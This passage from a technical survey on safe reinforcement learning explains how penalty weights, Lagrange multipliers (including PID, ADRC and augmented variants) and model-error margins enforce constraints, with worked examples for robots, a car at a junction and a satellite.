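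*Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter on optimisation, gives the general result on when a penalty is exact, meaning that minimising the penalised objective at some finite weight solves the constrained problem. The quadratic penalty is generally not exact. The sum of the absolute violations is exact, at least locally and under standard conditions, once its weight exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution. This multiplier is the rate at which the objective would improve if the limit moved outwards, which is 1 per metre for the car. Algorithms that adjust a penalty weight during training search for this number, and the weight is then usually called a Lagrange multiplier. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) states the same condition for control problems with state constraints.

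In continuous time, exactness also depends on how the penalty measures violations along a trajectory. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) proves exactness for linear systems with convex state constraints if the penalty is based on the largest violation at any moment and some control keeps the state strictly inside the limits. A penalty that integrates the violation over time needs a further condition on the multipliers. Without it, a very brief violation can improve the penalised objective however large the weight, because it adds so little to the integral.

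A bell-shaped penalty extends beyond the obstacle's boundary, so it also penalises safe states nearby. In the block-stacking task, this moved the point of lowest cost from the target to slightly above the tower. The penalty is also bounded, so a large enough reward can outweigh it. Its gradient is zero at the centre, so it gives the optimiser no direction for moving a trajectory that passes through the middle of an obstacle. Deisenroth and colleagues note that a hard constraint would correspond to very narrow bells with infinite weights.

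The constant penalty is exact but has no slope on either side of the boundary. This is less of a problem if the optimiser works with predicted distributions, because the expected penalty is then p times the predicted probability of a violation, which changes smoothly as the policy moves the distribution.

Quadratic penalties remain popular because they are smooth, and a designer can compensate for the leftover violation by tightening the limit. If the car would stop 10 centimetres past the limit, she can move the limit back by 10 centimetres. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues, 2020) combines a quadratic penalty with such margins for a simulated bioreactor. The method simulates many trajectories with an uncertain model, counts how many satisfy every constraint throughout, and computes a lower confidence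 bound on the true probability of satisfying them all. It then scales the margins up or down until this bound equals the required probability. The penalty weight still needs careful tuning, because too small a weight tends to produce a policy that ignores the constraints, and too large a weight tends to produce an overly cautious one.

### How large a constant penalty must be

Thomas and colleagues derive a sufficient size for a constant penalty in a deterministic system. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), treats every forbidden state as one the system never leaves, with a reward of −C at every step. In practice the episode ends when the system enters a forbidden state, and the algorithm assigns that state the discounted sum of these rewards, −C/(1 − γ).

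Call an action unsafe if it leads to a forbidden or irrecoverable state, and suppose that a violation then follows within H steps. In the best case, the agent receives the maximum reward r_max for H steps and −C at every step after that. The discounted total is

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

A safe action leads to a state from which the agent can avoid violations forever. In the worst case it receives the minimum reward r_min at every step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). Every safe action is better than every unsafe one if the second total exceeds the first, which rearranges to

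C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 for H = 10 and 1.73 for H = 100. Because the penalty applies at every step forever, these values are equivalent to one-time penalties of about 10.6 and 173, compared with a maximum total discounted reward of 100 for any policy.

The required penalty grows exponentially with H, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant violation while the agent collects reward on the way to it. If the car that needed ten seconds to stop made 50 decisions a second, H would be 500 and C would have to exceed 151, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 15,000.

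The derivation has a small error. Thomas and colleagues define H as the number of steps from an irrecoverable state to the violation, but their sum starts one step earlier, with the action that leads into that state. With their definition, the exponent should be H + 1, which raises the first threshold from 0.106 to 0.117.

The required penalty depends on the range of the rewards as well as their size. If every step uses fuel, so that rewards lie between −1 and 0, C must exceed 1.11 for H = 10. With C = 0.5, a policy that crashes immediately could score better than one that drives safely forever with a reward of −1 per step. However, the bound compares the best possible unsafe trajectory with the worst possible safe one, so a smaller penalty is often enough.

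### Extending the bound to a learned model

The derivation uses the true dynamics, which the agent does not know. Thomas and colleagues therefore assume a calibrated model in a strict sense: for every state and action, it returns a set of possible next states that always contains the true one. They then compute a worst-case value for each action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over s′ in the predicted set of [max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)]

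In forbidden states, −C replaces the reward and the system stays where it is. The true next state is always in the set, so the worst-case value cannot exceed the true penalised value. With C above the bound, every unsafe action has a true penalised value below r_min/(1 − γ), so its worst-case value is below that too. Any action whose worst-case value is at least r_min/(1 − γ) is therefore safe. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this threshold is zero.

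If a state has at least one such action, the policy that picks the action with the highest worst-case value is safe there. Far from the data, however, the predicted sets must be large to contain the true next state, and there may be no action that passes, in which case the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem also covers only one action at a time. After a safe action, the next state also has a safe action, but the model may be too uncertain there to identify it.

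Randomness causes a more serious problem. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues call an action p-irrecoverable if every policy that follows it has a probability of at least p of an eventual violation, and p-safe otherwise. They assume that a p-irrecoverable action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q. To make p-safe actions better than p-irrecoverable ones, they require C to exceed

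[r_max(1 − qγ^H) − (1 − p)r_min] / (qγ^H − p)

along with a second, similar bound. The formula works only if qγ^H is greater than p. But they note themselves that q is at most p, and γ^H is below 1, so the condition fails.

A fixed penalty C can separate actions with risk below p from those with risk above it only if there is a gap between the two groups' risks. Suppose p is 10%, and one action carries a risk of 9.9% while another carries 10.1%. Their expected penalties are almost the same, so a slightly higher reward is enough to make the second action score higher. Raising C widens the difference, but another pair of actions can always have risks even closer to 10%. Similarly, for some cost budgets that allow some violations, no fixed weight gives the right policy.

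### SMBPO in practice

SMBPO follows the usual loop, with an ensemble of neural networks as its model. After each episode on the real system, it finds the lowest and highest rewards so far and recalculates C from the bound. The formula is fixed, but C changes if the range of observed rewards widens. SMBPO then generates rollouts of H steps and trains a value network and the policy on a mixture of 10% real data and 90% rollouts.

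The value network estimates the total future reward of each action. In theory, it should learn from the worst prediction in the ensemble, but Thomas and colleagues train it on the average. They found that this worked better, probably because the worst case was too cautious and hindered exploration. Training on the average removes the guarantee. If one network in five predicts a violation and the others predict a safe state, the worst case treats the action as a violation, while the average gives the violation a weight of only one fifth. The ensemble's predictions may also miss the true next state, as they often did in the calibration tests on the four-legged robot, and the designer chooses H without knowing how long an irrecoverable state can take to end in a violation.

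The experiments tested SMBPO on four simulated robots, with five random seeds each and H = 10. The reward was for moving forward, with a small deduction for large actions. Hopper, Ant and Humanoid violated the constraint if they fell over, and Cheetah if its head touched the ground. Some of these tasks normally give a bonus for every step the robot stays upright. The experiments left this bonus out so that the reward would not already encode the constraint.

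SMBPO earned returns similar to or better than those of four model-free safe algorithms, with a fraction of their violations. Some of those algorithms adjust a Lagrange multiplier, but SMBPO also had the advantage of a model, so the result does not show that a fixed penalty is better than an adaptive one. The comparison with MBPO, the algorithm of Janner and colleagues, is more informative about the penalty because MBPO is SMBPO with C = 0. MBPO learned about as quickly but committed more violations.

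In a further test, they set C by hand. Larger values led to substantially fewer violations but slower growth in reward. The theory does not predict this trade-off, because in it any C above the threshold gives the same optimal policy. The trade-off arises while the agent is still learning, when its model and value estimates are wrong.

### Safe value functions

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, study the same question for deterministic systems without a learned model. They apply a single penalty p on failure and compare the penalised problem with the constrained one, in which the agent maximises reward using only policies that never fail. They prove that if the time from entering an irrecoverable state to failure has an upper limit T_f, there is a finite threshold p* above which every optimal policy of the penalised problem is safe and optimal for the constrained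 one.

For this to hold, leaving the set of recoverable states must always be worse than staying in it. Raising p lowers the value of irrecoverable states without limit, since failure is certain and comes within T_f. It does not lower the value of recoverable states below the return of a safe policy, because a safe policy never incurs the penalty. Raising the penalty beyond p* therefore does not reduce the reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and T_f = 10, their formula gives a threshold of at most about 12.7, close to the 10.6 from the SMBPO bound.

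One of their examples is a robot on a shelf. The reward is −1 while it drives on the shelf, 0 once it reaches the safe far end, and +1 while it falls after driving off. It incurs the penalty when it hits the ground and breaks. In their settings, the shelf takes five time units to cross and the discount at time t is e^(−t), so the penalty must exceed about 4.4 if the fall lasts one time unit, 39 if it lasts three and 295 if it lasts five.

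If the robot received the penalty at the ledge instead of on the ground, a penalty of 2 would be enough however long the fall. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise penalising the earliest states from which failure is inevitable, but the designer rarely knows where those states are.

The threshold also depends on how the designer writes the reward. In a second example, a simulated satellite has to hold a target orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range:

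- If the only reward is 1 for being at rest at the target, any positive penalty is enough, because the satellite earns nothing on a trajectory that ends in failure.
- If the satellite earns 1 whenever it is near the target height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to be 111. The reward now pays it for passing through at speeds from which it cannot recover.
- If the reward instead charges 1 for high speed plus a cost for using the thruster, the penalty has to be at least 136. Some safe states now have long, costly recoveries, which makes a quick failure look cheap.

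Designers often add such intermediate rewards to speed up learning. A penalty that was large enough before the change may then be too small.

The proof requires exact values for every state. With a neural network, changing the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so a large penalty on irrecoverable states can lower the estimates for safe states nearby. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety when a neural network estimates the values, as in SMBPO and most current algorithms.

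### Policies that keep some randomness

SMBPO trains its policy with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, equal to a temperature α times the entropy of the policy's choice of action. *Viability of Future Actions*, a 2025 extension of the theory of safe value functions, shows that no finite penalty is exact for such policies. The optimal policy gives every action a nonzero probability, proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the action's value.

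The probability can still be very small. Suppose there are two actions, and the safe one has a value 10 higher. The policy picks the unsafe action with probability 0.005% if the temperature α is 1, 0.7% if α is 2 and 12% if α is 5. To keep the probability constant, the difference in value has to grow in proportion to the temperature, and the penalty has to grow with it. For systems with finitely many states and actions, the paper proves that a large enough finite penalty brings the probability of every unsafe action below any chosen level, and that above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each recoverable state is safe. A designer can therefore remove the randomness after training by always taking the most likely action, but this does not prevent violations during training.

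Randomness also has an advantage, because a safe policy near a forbidden region has fewer actions to choose from and so receives a smaller entropy bonus, which pushes it away from the boundary. In the paper's pendulum test, the reward was highest at a lean of 40 degrees, which the motor was too weak to hold, and passing 90 degrees incurred a penalty of 90. Policies trained at higher temperatures settled closer to upright and withstood stronger disturbances to their actions. On Hopper, with a penalty of 500, higher temperatures also made the policy more robust, but the robot moved more slowly and in some cases learned to stand still.

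### When the weight is too large

Massiani and colleagues advise against choosing an enormous penalty, even if larger ones do no harm in theory. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, because an arbitrarily large one can cause poor exploration and a badly conditioned problem.

A large penalty discourages exploration because even a small predicted risk of violation can outweigh the reward. In the car example, the penalty is 15,000 and no policy can earn more than 100. If the model predicts a 1% risk that a manoeuvre will cause an immediate violation, the expected penalty is 150, so the agent will avoid the manoeuvre if it has any safe alternative, such as standing still. The 1% estimate may come only from a lack of data, but the agent will not collect the data that would correct it.

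The gradients also become noisier. If one rollout in a thousand violates the constraint, this penalty adds 15 to the average cost but gives the cost of a single rollout a standard deviation of about 470. Averaging over 100 rollouts still leaves a standard error of about 47, which can hide most differences in reward between policies. With a quadratic penalty, increasing the weight makes the objective curve more steeply across the boundary but hardly changes its curvature along the boundary. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods* warns that many standard optimisers perform poorly on such a function. Plain gradient descent makes very slow progress along the boundary when its steps are small enough to be stable across it.

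The same mismatch in scale affects value estimates. A value network trained on squared error has to fit targets of −15,000 for violations and between 0 and 100 for safe behaviour. A 1% error on a violation target is larger than the whole range of safe targets, so training concentrates on fitting the violations at the expense of the differences between safe actions. *Viability of Future Actions* also warns that too high a penalty may make training numerically unstable when a network approximates the values.

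If the penalty is too small, the optimiser can settle on a policy that violates the constraints, because the gain in the objective outweighs the penalty. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, still list this as a weakness of penalty methods, saying that the weights must be carefully tuned, and often large, to avoid both persistent violations and excessive caution.

The thresholds give limited help with tuning because they depend on quantities the designer rarely knows, such as the longest time to failure. Control engineers have the same problem with exact penalties. *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates* (2013) notes that the weight must exceed the largest multiplier over all feasible starting states, which is generally unknown, and so treats the weight as a tuning parameter. The designer can try several weights in a simulator and keep the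 best, but on a real robot each weight that is too small may cause some collisions.

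## Penalty weights adjusted during training

Many algorithms adjust the penalty weight during training instead of trying several fixed weights. They raise it while the policy is too unsafe and lower it while the policy is safer than required. If the constraint bans all violations, the weight only has to become large enough to prevent them. Setting the weight is harder for a cost budget, because the policy can miss the best solution by being too cautious as well as by violating too often.

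### Why a budget differs from a ban

Suppose an agent makes one decision per episode. Action A earns 1 and costs 1, while action B earns and costs nothing. If the budget is zero, the agent must always choose B, and any penalty weight above 1 makes it do so. If the budget is 0.5, the best policy chooses each action half the time, which earns 0.5 on average and uses the whole budget.

No fixed weight reliably leads to this policy. If the agent picks A with probability p, its reward minus its weighted cost is (1 − λ)p, where λ is the weight. For λ below 1, this is largest at p = 1, so the agent always picks A and its cost is twice the budget. For λ above 1, it always picks B and earns nothing. At exactly 1, the objective is zero for every p, so optimising it does not favour one half over any other value.

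*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example to show that some constrained problems have no equivalent fixed reward. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return. The agent does best by choosing at random between the two allowed moves, which leads it to spend a third of its time in each place.

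A weighted reward could replace the requirements, giving 1 for each step at the base and a weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base whenever it can and spends half its time there. If either is above 1, it stays forever in the region with the larger weight. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect such cases to be common. A constrained problem often needs a random policy, but an unconstrained one always has an optimal policy without randomness. A weighted reward can therefore make a random policy optimal only by making it tie with one that isn't random.

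Not every budget causes this difficulty. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) plots the highest return achievable at each level of cost. The right weight for a budget is the slope of this curve at that cost. In the two-action example the curve is a straight line with slope 1, so all budgets between 0 and 1 share the same weight. If reward instead rose with the square root of cost, the slope would be 1 only at a cost of 0.25. A fixed weight of 1 would then lead to exactly that cost, though the designer would still have to know the slope to choose the weight.

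### The Lagrange multiplier update

A Lagrange multiplier searches for this weight automatically. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the policy's average cost J_c with the budget d and sets

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

where η is a step size. Suppose that in each round the optimiser finds the best policy for the current weight. With η = 0.6 and a starting weight of zero, the two-action example goes as follows:

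| Round | Weight | Action chosen | Cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | A | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.6 | A | +0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | A | +0.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | B | −0.5 |
| 6 | 0.9 | A | +0.5 |
| 7 | 1.2 | B | −0.5 |

The weight then alternates between 0.9 and 1.2 forever. After 100 rounds the agent has chosen A 52 times, so its average cost is 0.52 and approaching the budget, but every individual policy is wrong. Dividing η by ten keeps the weight closer to 1, but the policy still switches between A and B, and the agent chooses A for 34 rounds before it first chooses B.

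Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare, the long-run averages satisfy them too, and the reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to η. The theorem applies to the sequence of policies as a whole, so it does not guarantee that the policy from any single round is close to optimal.

Their remedy is to make the weight an input to the policy. They train the policy for a range of weights and keep updating the weight after deployment, so that it records how far the agent is behind on each requirement. The designer could also save all the policies and draw one at random for each episode, but this is impractical with large networks because averaging their parameters does not average their behaviour.

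Another option is to let the agent observe how much of its budget remains. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that does this and gives an infinite penalty once the budget runs out. The agent must then stay within the budget in every episode, which is stricter than the original requirement to do so on average. A large enough fixed penalty can enforce this stricter requirement.

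Randomness in the policy can also break the tie. With an entropy bonus at temperature α, the agent in the example picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp((λ − 1)/α)), which falls smoothly as the weight rises and equals one half at λ = 1. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RPG-PD, which combines an entropy bonus with a quadratic term on the multiplier. With both, the latest policy converges, not just the average over all rounds, but it converges to the solution of a slightly altered problem.

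### Why the weight lags, and what PID terms add

In practice each update changes the policy only a little, so it doesn't jump from A to B. Suppose p starts at 0.5 and changes by 0.1(1 − λ) per round, with η = 0.4 and a starting weight of zero. The cost climbs to 1 by round 8, when the weight passes 1 and the policy starts to turn back. The weight keeps growing while the cost is above the budget, so it peaks at about 2 around round 16, when the cost returns to 0.5. That weight then drives the cost to zero by round 24.

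In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) recognised this way of adjusting the penalty weight as integral control, in which a controller responds to the running sum of past errors. The weight therefore trails the cost by a quarter of a cycle when they oscillate. They saw oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks, where simulated robots have to reach goals without touching hazards.

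The lag is longer if the policy has to relearn its behaviour. When Calvo-Fullana and colleagues trained their monitoring agent with small policy updates, one weight passed 1 at about iteration 382,000 and kept rising, but the policy did not switch until about iteration 390,000.

Stooke and colleagues therefore add two terms to the integral:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_c − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J_c − J_prev))

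Here I is the running sum of J_c − d, and the algorithm keeps this sum from falling below zero. J_prev is the cost in the previous round. The designer sets the gains K. The proportional term, with gain K_P, responds to the current excess and shrinks as soon as the excess does. In the small-step example, adding this term with K_P = 4 limits the peak cost to 0.69, and the cost then settles at 0.5 without dropping below it.

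The derivative term responds to a rising cost even within the budget. If the budget is 25 and the cost rises from 15 to 20, the term adds 5K_D to the weight. It has no effect when the cost falls. On one task with a four-legged robot, adding this term removed the overshoot that remained with the other two.

A large integral gain can also suppress the oscillations, but in the experiments it lowered returns and made the weight swing between extremes. Adding a proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of integral gains while keeping returns high. The gains still depend on the units of reward, so if all rewards are multiplied by ten, the right weight and all the gains are ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, so that a large weight does not cause an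 equally large change in the policy.

Later results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and the plain multiplier update, even after substantial tuning. Spoor and colleagues found that neither rule was consistently better. On a navigation task with a budget of 10, the plain update ended with an average cost of 9.1 and PID with 27.5. On a pushing task with a budget of 25, the plain update ended at 25.4 and PID at 20.4, and PID also earned more reward. Spoor and colleagues used a proportional gain of 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main comparison. Different tuning may explain part of the disagreement, but a method that needs the right gains for each task does not remove the work of choosing a weight.

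### Augmented Lagrangians

An augmented Lagrangian adds a quadratic penalty to the multiplier. While the constraint is active, the policy maximises

J − λ(J_c − d) − ½ρ(J_c − d)²

where J is the expected reward and ρ is a penalty factor. In the two-action example, this objective has a single best policy, p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/ρ, as long as that lies between 0 and 1. With ρ = 4 and a weight of zero, the optimiser picks p = 0.75. The multiplier update then uses ρ as its step size and raises the weight to 4 × 0.25 = 1. In the next round the optimiser picks p = 0.5, and the weight stops changing.

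The quadratic term stops the switching, and the multiplier removes the violation that a quadratic penalty alone would leave. The square applies to the policy's average cost, so no fixed reward for individual actions could have the same effect.

The gradient of this objective uses an effective weight of λ + ρ(J_c − d), which resembles proportional control. This weight changes as the optimiser updates the policy, whereas PID fixes the weight for the whole round. If the optimiser fully solved each round, PID would still switch between A and B.

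Belouadah and colleagues add a quadratic penalty only while the policy exceeds the budget, so the solutions of the original problem do not change. They adjust the penalty's size to how steeply the cost responds to the policy's parameters. Suppose the cost is 5 over budget. If it falls by 10 for each unit of change in the parameters, a change of half a unit removes the excess, but if it falls by 1, the parameters have to change by 5 units. The effective weight is λ + αg/(‖∇g‖² + ε), where g is the excess, ∇g its gradient, α the fraction of the excess to remove and ε a small constant. The correction is therefore smaller where the cost is steep and a large step would overshoot.

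### A moving target for the cost

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the penalty weight using active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a method from control engineering. Costs change during training for many reasons besides the weight, such as noise in the estimates or a policy that has learned to move faster. ADRC treats these influences together as one disturbance, estimates it from recent costs and adjusts the weight to cancel it.

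It also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens gradually. If the cost is initially steady at x_0, the target after t updates is

r(t) = d + (x_0 − d)(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With a starting cost of 100, a budget of 25 and c = 0.1, the target falls to about 80 after 10 updates and 40 after 30. The multiplier therefore does not build up a huge sum in the first rounds, when most policies are far over budget.

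Like the PID weight, the ADRC weight is a sum of proportional, integral and derivative terms, but it applies them to the gap between the cost and the moving target and adds a small correction for the target's acceleration. Estimating the disturbance is therefore equivalent to a particular choice of PID gains. On a simulated racing-car task, the violation rate during training was 84% with the plain update, 79% with PID and 33% with ADRC. ADRC's rate rose to 65% without the moving target, so much of the benefit seems to come from the target.

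ADRC has a formula for the minimum value of one gain, but the other gains still affect the violation rate. Changing the proportional gain from 0.01 to 1 on the same task raised the rate from 20% to 70%. The target also allows violations early in training by design, which makes it less suitable for learning on a physical robot.

### A separate weight for each state

A single weight for the whole policy applies equally to every state. At the junction, the car needs no penalty 300 metres from the crossing, but a strong one near the point where it can no longer stop. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) therefore trains a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state s. In theory, the multiplier is zero where the constraint does not affect the best policy, is positive and finite where the constraint restricts that policy, and grows without limit in states from which no policy can meet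 the constraint. In practice, the algorithm treats any value above a set threshold as infinite. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion planner for autonomous driving, does the same.

Training such a network with the usual multiplier update makes the oscillations worse. Zhang, Yang and colleagues give two reasons. First, raising the multiplier at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby, because the network generalises. Second, when the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the network trains on fewer hazardous states and can stop assigning them high multipliers.

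Their algorithm, ALaM, computes a target for each state and trains the network to match it:

λ_target(s) = max(0, λ(s) + ρF(s))

F(s) is the expected discounted number of violating steps from s. The policy's objective includes the matching quadratic penalty. ALaM raises ρ by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to 5, and updates the multiplier network once every 200 policy updates. On eight simulated tasks, it had the best overall balance of return and cost. Replacing the regression with the usual gradient update brought back stronger oscillations.

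The multipliers also reflected the robot's dynamics, which a single weight cannot do. As the robot's speed increased, the region of high multipliers around each obstacle grew with the stopping distance, even at speeds the robot had rarely reached in training.

ALaM's convergence proof assumes that the reward is concave and the constraint convex in the policy, and that the networks can represent the exact solution. These assumptions generally fail for neural-network policies. The experiments relax the ban slightly, allowing F(s) to reach 0.1, to avoid overly cautious policies. Some slack is needed because F(s) cannot be negative, so under a strict ban the update can raise a multiplier but never lower it.

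### SafePen's full loop

SafePen also adjusts a weight, but it does so before the policy runs. Its objective is R + ξQ, where R is the predicted reward, Q is the predicted probability of a safe trajectory and ξ is the weight. After some initial data collection, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It fits the Gaussian process model to all the data.
2. It optimises the policy for R + ξQ and calculates Q for the result.
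3. If Q is below the threshold, for example 90%, it blocks the policy, multiplies ξ by a constant above 1 and goes back to step 2.
4. If Q is above the threshold, it runs the policy on the real system and records the data. If Q is also above a second, higher limit, it lowers ξ first.
5. It stops if the policy has done the task, and otherwise returns to step 1.

Suppose the car at the junction can accelerate or wait. Accelerating has a predicted reward of 8 and is safe with probability 60%, while waiting has a predicted reward of 5 and is safe with probability 97%. With ξ = 5, accelerating scores 11 and waiting scores 9.85, so the optimiser selects accelerating. SafePen blocks this policy and doubles ξ to 10. Waiting now scores 14.7 and accelerating scores 14, so the car waits. If the higher limit is 95%, SafePen then halves ξ to 5 for the next iteration, and the optimiser may select accelerating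 again. The weight oscillates as a multiplier would, but the unsafe policy in each cycle is used only in the model.

Polymenakos and colleagues recommend starting with a high ξ so that the first policies are cautious. Data from these policies improve the model before ξ falls and performance becomes more important. Because of the check, a poor starting value mainly increases the computation needed.

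The term that ξ multiplies does not have to be Q, since the check uses Q in any case. However, in a test with 32 training runs per version, training with Q produced a controller in every run, while training with log Q failed to produce one in four runs and training with the sum of the per-step probabilities failed in six. The apparent advantage of log Q is that its gradient is still useful when Q is very small. For example, if each of 25 steps is safe with probability 50%, Q is about 0.00000003 and its gradient is almost zero.

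### What the weight responds to

SafePen responds to predicted risk, so it can reject a dangerous policy before running it. But if the model wrongly gives a dangerous policy a 97% chance of being safe, SafePen runs it and may also lower ξ. A collision affects ξ only through the data it adds, which may or may not correct the model's prediction for the next policy.

A multiplier that uses real costs does not depend on the model in this way, but it can rise only after violations occur. It also requires many episodes, because rare violations give a noisy signal. Suppose the tolerated rate is 10% and the algorithm runs ten episodes between updates. If the policy's true violation rate is exactly 10%, there is a 26% chance of two or more violations, which would raise the weight. Even if the true rate is 20%, there is an 11% chance of no violations, which would lower it.

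Using costs from rollouts avoids both problems. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) uses a proportional-integral rule to update the penalty weight from the probability, under a model, that a trajectory is safe. It replaces the yes-or-no test of safety with a smooth approximation so that the optimiser can compute gradients through the rollouts. This made learning at least five times as fast as with a popular model-free method.

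Their method assumes a reasonable model with a suitable amount of uncertainty. If the model fails to predict a hazard, the predicted costs stay below the limit and the penalty weight falls, possibly to zero, while the real system keeps violating the constraint. More model rollouts do not help, because they all share the same error. The algorithm of Ma and colleagues therefore adds a margin for model error to the predicted costs and adjusts that margin using real costs.

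### Signs of trouble

Oscillation is easy to recognise when the cost and the weight rise and fall in regular cycles, with the weight a quarter of a cycle behind. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of benchmark tasks, warns that too high a learning rate for the multiplier causes excessive oscillation, while too low a rate slows training. Large proportional or derivative gains can also cause oscillation. The average cost over all of training may hide the problem, because cautious policies in one half of the cycle offset unsafe ones in the other.

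A weight can also grow too large early in training and take a long time to fall. Peng and colleagues consider a required safety probability of 99.9%. If the current policies are 50% safe, the integral rises by 0.499 at each update. Once they are perfectly safe, it falls by only 0.001 per update, so undoing ten updates at 50% safety takes 4,990 updates. Meanwhile, the policy is far too cautious, with a cost well below the budget and a high weight that falls very slowly. Peng and colleagues prevent this excessive growth by slowing or stopping the integral while the violation is large and leaving the proportional term to respond.

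If the cost levels off above the budget while the weight keeps rising, there may be no policy that meets the constraint. Suppose 5% of episodes start in states from which no policy is safe, and the budget allows violations in only 3%. The weight then grows without limit, and the policy gives up more and more reward in the other 95% of episodes, where it was already safe. Capping the weight stops the growth but does not make the budget achievable. State-dependent weights can limit the loss of reward to those starting states. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the weights grow without limit only for starting states from which no policy is safe, so the agent ignores reward there but can still pursue it elsewhere.

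In SafePen, the same problem appears as a series of blocked policies. In one of the 48 junction runs, the predicted safety was still below 90% after 20 cycles, and the algorithm never ran a policy. In such a case, there may be no safe policy, but the optimiser may also be stuck, or the model may be too uncertain to predict at least 90% safety for a policy that is safe. Raising ξ does not reduce the model's uncertainty. As ξ grows, the optimiser ends up maximising Q alone, and if the highest Q possible under the model is 85%, every policy fails the check. With no policy running, SafePen collects no new data that could reduce the uncertainty.

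## Adding a margin for model error to predicted costs

Penalty weights act on predicted violations, so they do nothing about a violation that the model fails to predict. Adding a margin for model error can help by raising the predicted cost wherever the model may be wrong. If the budget is 10, a policy with a predicted cost of 9 and a margin of 3 fails because the total is 12. It is hard to decide how large the margin has to be.

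### How an optimiser finds the model's mistakes

A model that is right on average can still be wrong about the policy the optimiser picks. Suppose 100 high-reward policies each have a true cost of 12, against a budget of 10, and the model's cost estimates have independent errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each policy has only a 2.3% chance of a predicted cost below 10. But there is a 90% chance that at least one appears to meet the budget, and the optimiser will choose it if the truly safe policies have lower rewards.

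*RENEW* (2026) describes this problem, known as model exploitation, as the central vulnerability of model-based reinforcement learning. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) addresses it by training the model in a game against a policy that searches for the model's inaccuracies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines exploitation as the model ranking some pair of policies in the wrong order. This can happen even when prediction error is low, because two policies can be so close in value that a tiny error reverses their order. Choosing the wrong one then does little harm, so the paper also defines a relaxed version of exploitation with a tolerance ε, and derives a planning horizon within which a model with a given error avoids this version.

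Short horizons seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a planner that looks a few steps ahead and replans at every step. On a two-link pendulum swing-up task, the planner's predicted returns were close to its actual returns over three training seeds with ten test episodes each, but the test measured only reward, not constraint costs.

### The cost simulation lemma

Ma and colleagues bound how far a policy's true cost can exceed its predicted cost. Let J_c be the true expected discounted cost, Ĵ_c the cost under the learned model, and V(s) the true expected discounted cost from state s onwards.

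The derivation moves from one to the other a step at a time. Imagine a trajectory that follows the model for its first k transitions and the real system after that. With k = 0 its expected cost is J_c, and as k grows its cost approaches Ĵ_c. Raising k by one changes a single transition, the one that leaves the state at step k. Everything before it still comes from the model and everything after it from the real system, so the cost changes only because the next state s′ has a different distribution. Adding up these changes gives

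J_c − Ĵ_c = E_model Σ_t γ^(t+1) [E_real V(s′) − E_model V(s′)]

where the outer expectation is over the states and actions in the model's rollouts.

Now let D(s, a) be the total variation distance between the real and predicted distributions of the next state. This is the share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for a completely wrong one. If V always lies between 0 and β, misplacing a share D of the probability changes the expected value of V by at most βD. Therefore

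J_c ≤ E_model Σ_t γ^t [c(s_t, a_t) + γβD(s_t, a_t)]

This is the cost simulation lemma. The margin is γβD per step and depends only on errors along the predicted trajectory, so the model can be wrong about states the policy never visits. The algorithm can also estimate the lemma's right-hand side from rollouts if it has an upper bound on D.

Ma and colleagues state the lemma with weights that sum to 1, which multiplies both sides by 1 − γ and removes the factor 1/(1 − γ). One line of their proof includes this factor on the left side only, but the last line correctly omits it. They also define the distance using functions between −1 and 1, which would make it twice the total variation. Using functions between 0 and 1 fixes this, and is enough because costs are never negative.

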